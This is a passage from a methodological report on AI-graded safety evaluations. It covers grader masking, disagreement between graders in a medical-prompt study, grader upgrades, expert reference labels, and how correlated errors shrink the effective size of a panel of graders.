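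Before grading, the evaluator should set a limit in percentage points below which a difference is too small to matter, based on the size of effect that would influence a decision. The standard range that Dubois and colleagues mention for this purpose, −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale, would be misleading here. The interaction in the chatbot example is −0.16, which is inside that range, yet it raised the measured benefit by about half.

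If all the grading was unmasked, no statistical model can detect a bias that every grader shares, because uniform leniency towards treated responses would look exactly like a real benefit. The analysis needs masked verdicts, trusted reference labels or both.

### A safety gain that depended on the grader

Masked grading can still give the wrong answer if the grader's standard is wrong. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that told four models to list the evidence present and missing in a medical case, and not to give a firm diagnosis without enough evidence. An AI grader marked responses unsafe if they were overconfident.

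According to the main grader, GPT-5.4-nano, the prompt reduced unsafe responses from 49.3% to 24.7% across 1,200 matched pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same pairs and found a reduction of only 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 responses both graders scored, GPT marked 1,147 unsafe that Claude marked safe, and the reverse happened 15 times.

Three physicians then reviewed samples without knowing the model, the prompt or either grader's verdict. In one sample, Afrasyab excluded a physician who had labelled 88% of responses unsafe and given nearly identical explanations. The other two agreed with Claude on all 46 usable cases that only GPT had marked unsafe. In a separate sample of 72 responses, chosen without regard to the graders' verdicts, GPT flagged all six that most physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

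That false-positive rate can't apply to the treated arm of the main study, where GPT marked only 24.7% of all responses unsafe. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, 33%, is too high. The physicians' sample may have contained harder cases, or GPT may have wrongly marked fewer safe responses unsafe when they followed the new prompt. If the second explanation is right, part of the 24.7-point gain came from a difference in grading error between the arms. Physicians could distinguish these explanations by rating random samples from both arms.

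The new prompt also put four section headings in every response, such as "Evidence missing", which could show a grader or physician which arm the response came from. Afrasyab tested two more prompts with the same headings. GPT marked 37.7% of responses unsafe with a neutral instruction and 79.8% with an instruction to commit to an answer, so the headings alone were not enough to get a response marked safe.

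But the neutral version still scored 9.0 points better than the standard prompt. Afrasyab attributes this to more structured reasoning, though a grader that gave some credit for headings would produce the same result. Grading the same responses with and without their headings would distinguish between these explanations.

### Replacing the grader

A developer that upgrades its grader between two safety evaluations can mistake the effect of the upgrade for a change in safety. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept responses fixed and compared successive versions of two grader families on four datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed an improvement in accuracy that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were upgrades from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size.

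No grader was the most accurate on every dataset, so a newer version isn't necessarily better for a particular test. The study didn't cover safety, but a developer can follow its design when an old grader is about to become unavailable. The old and new graders should both score the same responses from both arms. If the measured effect differs between graders, the developer can report the difference instead of attributing it to the tested model.

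### What masked human grading adds

The crossed design measures how much unmasking changes a grader's verdicts, but it can't show whether the masked verdicts are right. Human experts can provide reference verdicts for comparison, provided they don't know the arm, the expected result or the AI grader's verdict.

Having experts review only the 31 responses whose verdicts changed takes the least expert time. If they judge most of the 12 treated responses that changed to safe to be unsafe, the cues led the grader to miss failures, but if they judge most of them safe, the cues happened to correct false alarms. This review does not detect errors that the grader made in both conditions.

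To estimate those errors, experts need to label random samples from each arm. Samples of difficult cases help find failures but can misrepresent how often the grader errs. Under one prompt in Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's positive labels were correct in a sample of difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

The evaluator can then calculate the effect twice on the same responses, once from the experts' labels and once from the AI grader's. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how far the grader distorts the effect. With the error rates from the earlier examples and 200 expert labels per arm, this estimate would be uncertain by about 4.7 points either way, roughly as large as the true 5-point benefit. Reducing the uncertainty to 2 points would take about 1,100 expert labels per arm.

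Lee and colleagues describe another method, which estimates the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate from labelled examples and uses them to correct its scores. When comparing two models, the evaluator should estimate these rates separately in each arm because, as Fiedler notes, a calibration may not hold equally for both models. Crayton tried this with 48 labelled responses per arm and got a corrected effect of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When the reference grader scored all 300 matched cases, the effect was 7.0 points, with a much narrower interval of 2.1 to 11.8.

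Experts make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if an evaluator treats human labels as the truth, the grader's estimated error rates will measure how often it disagrees with those people, not how often it is wrong. The evaluator can correct for known human error rates if people and the grader err independently on responses of the same true quality. That assumption fails if both give credit for safe-sounding words, which is a reason to remove such words before the experts see the responses.

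### What a panel of graders adds

Running the crossed design with several graders shows whether the bias is peculiar to one of them. A panel also averages out some random error, but less than its size suggests, because graders tend to make mistakes on the same responses. Hossain and colleagues measure this with an effective number of graders:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of graders and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain and colleagues used ten graders (five small models with two prompts each), which had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an effective number of 2.2 for nine graders. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

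More accurate graders can share even more of their errors. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Their majority verdict was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. With that correlation, any number of graders would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones. A combination of six frontier models and five smaller ones was equivalent to 3.1 independent graders, and its majority verdict was right 71% of the time, so variety helped more than adding similar models would have.

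Asking the same grader again improves accuracy even less. In the grader-replacement study, the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of items in one benchmark, and the majority vote from five tries was right on 48.2%.

The effective number describes how well a panel averages out errors that vary from response to response. It doesn't measure a bias that affects one arm more than the other. If showing the arm label adds 1.5 points to one grader's measured effect, 2 points to a second's and 3.25 to a third's, the panel's average will be 2.25 points too high. Adding more graders with the same tendency will make that average more precise but no closer to the truth, so a panel needs masking as much as a single grader does.
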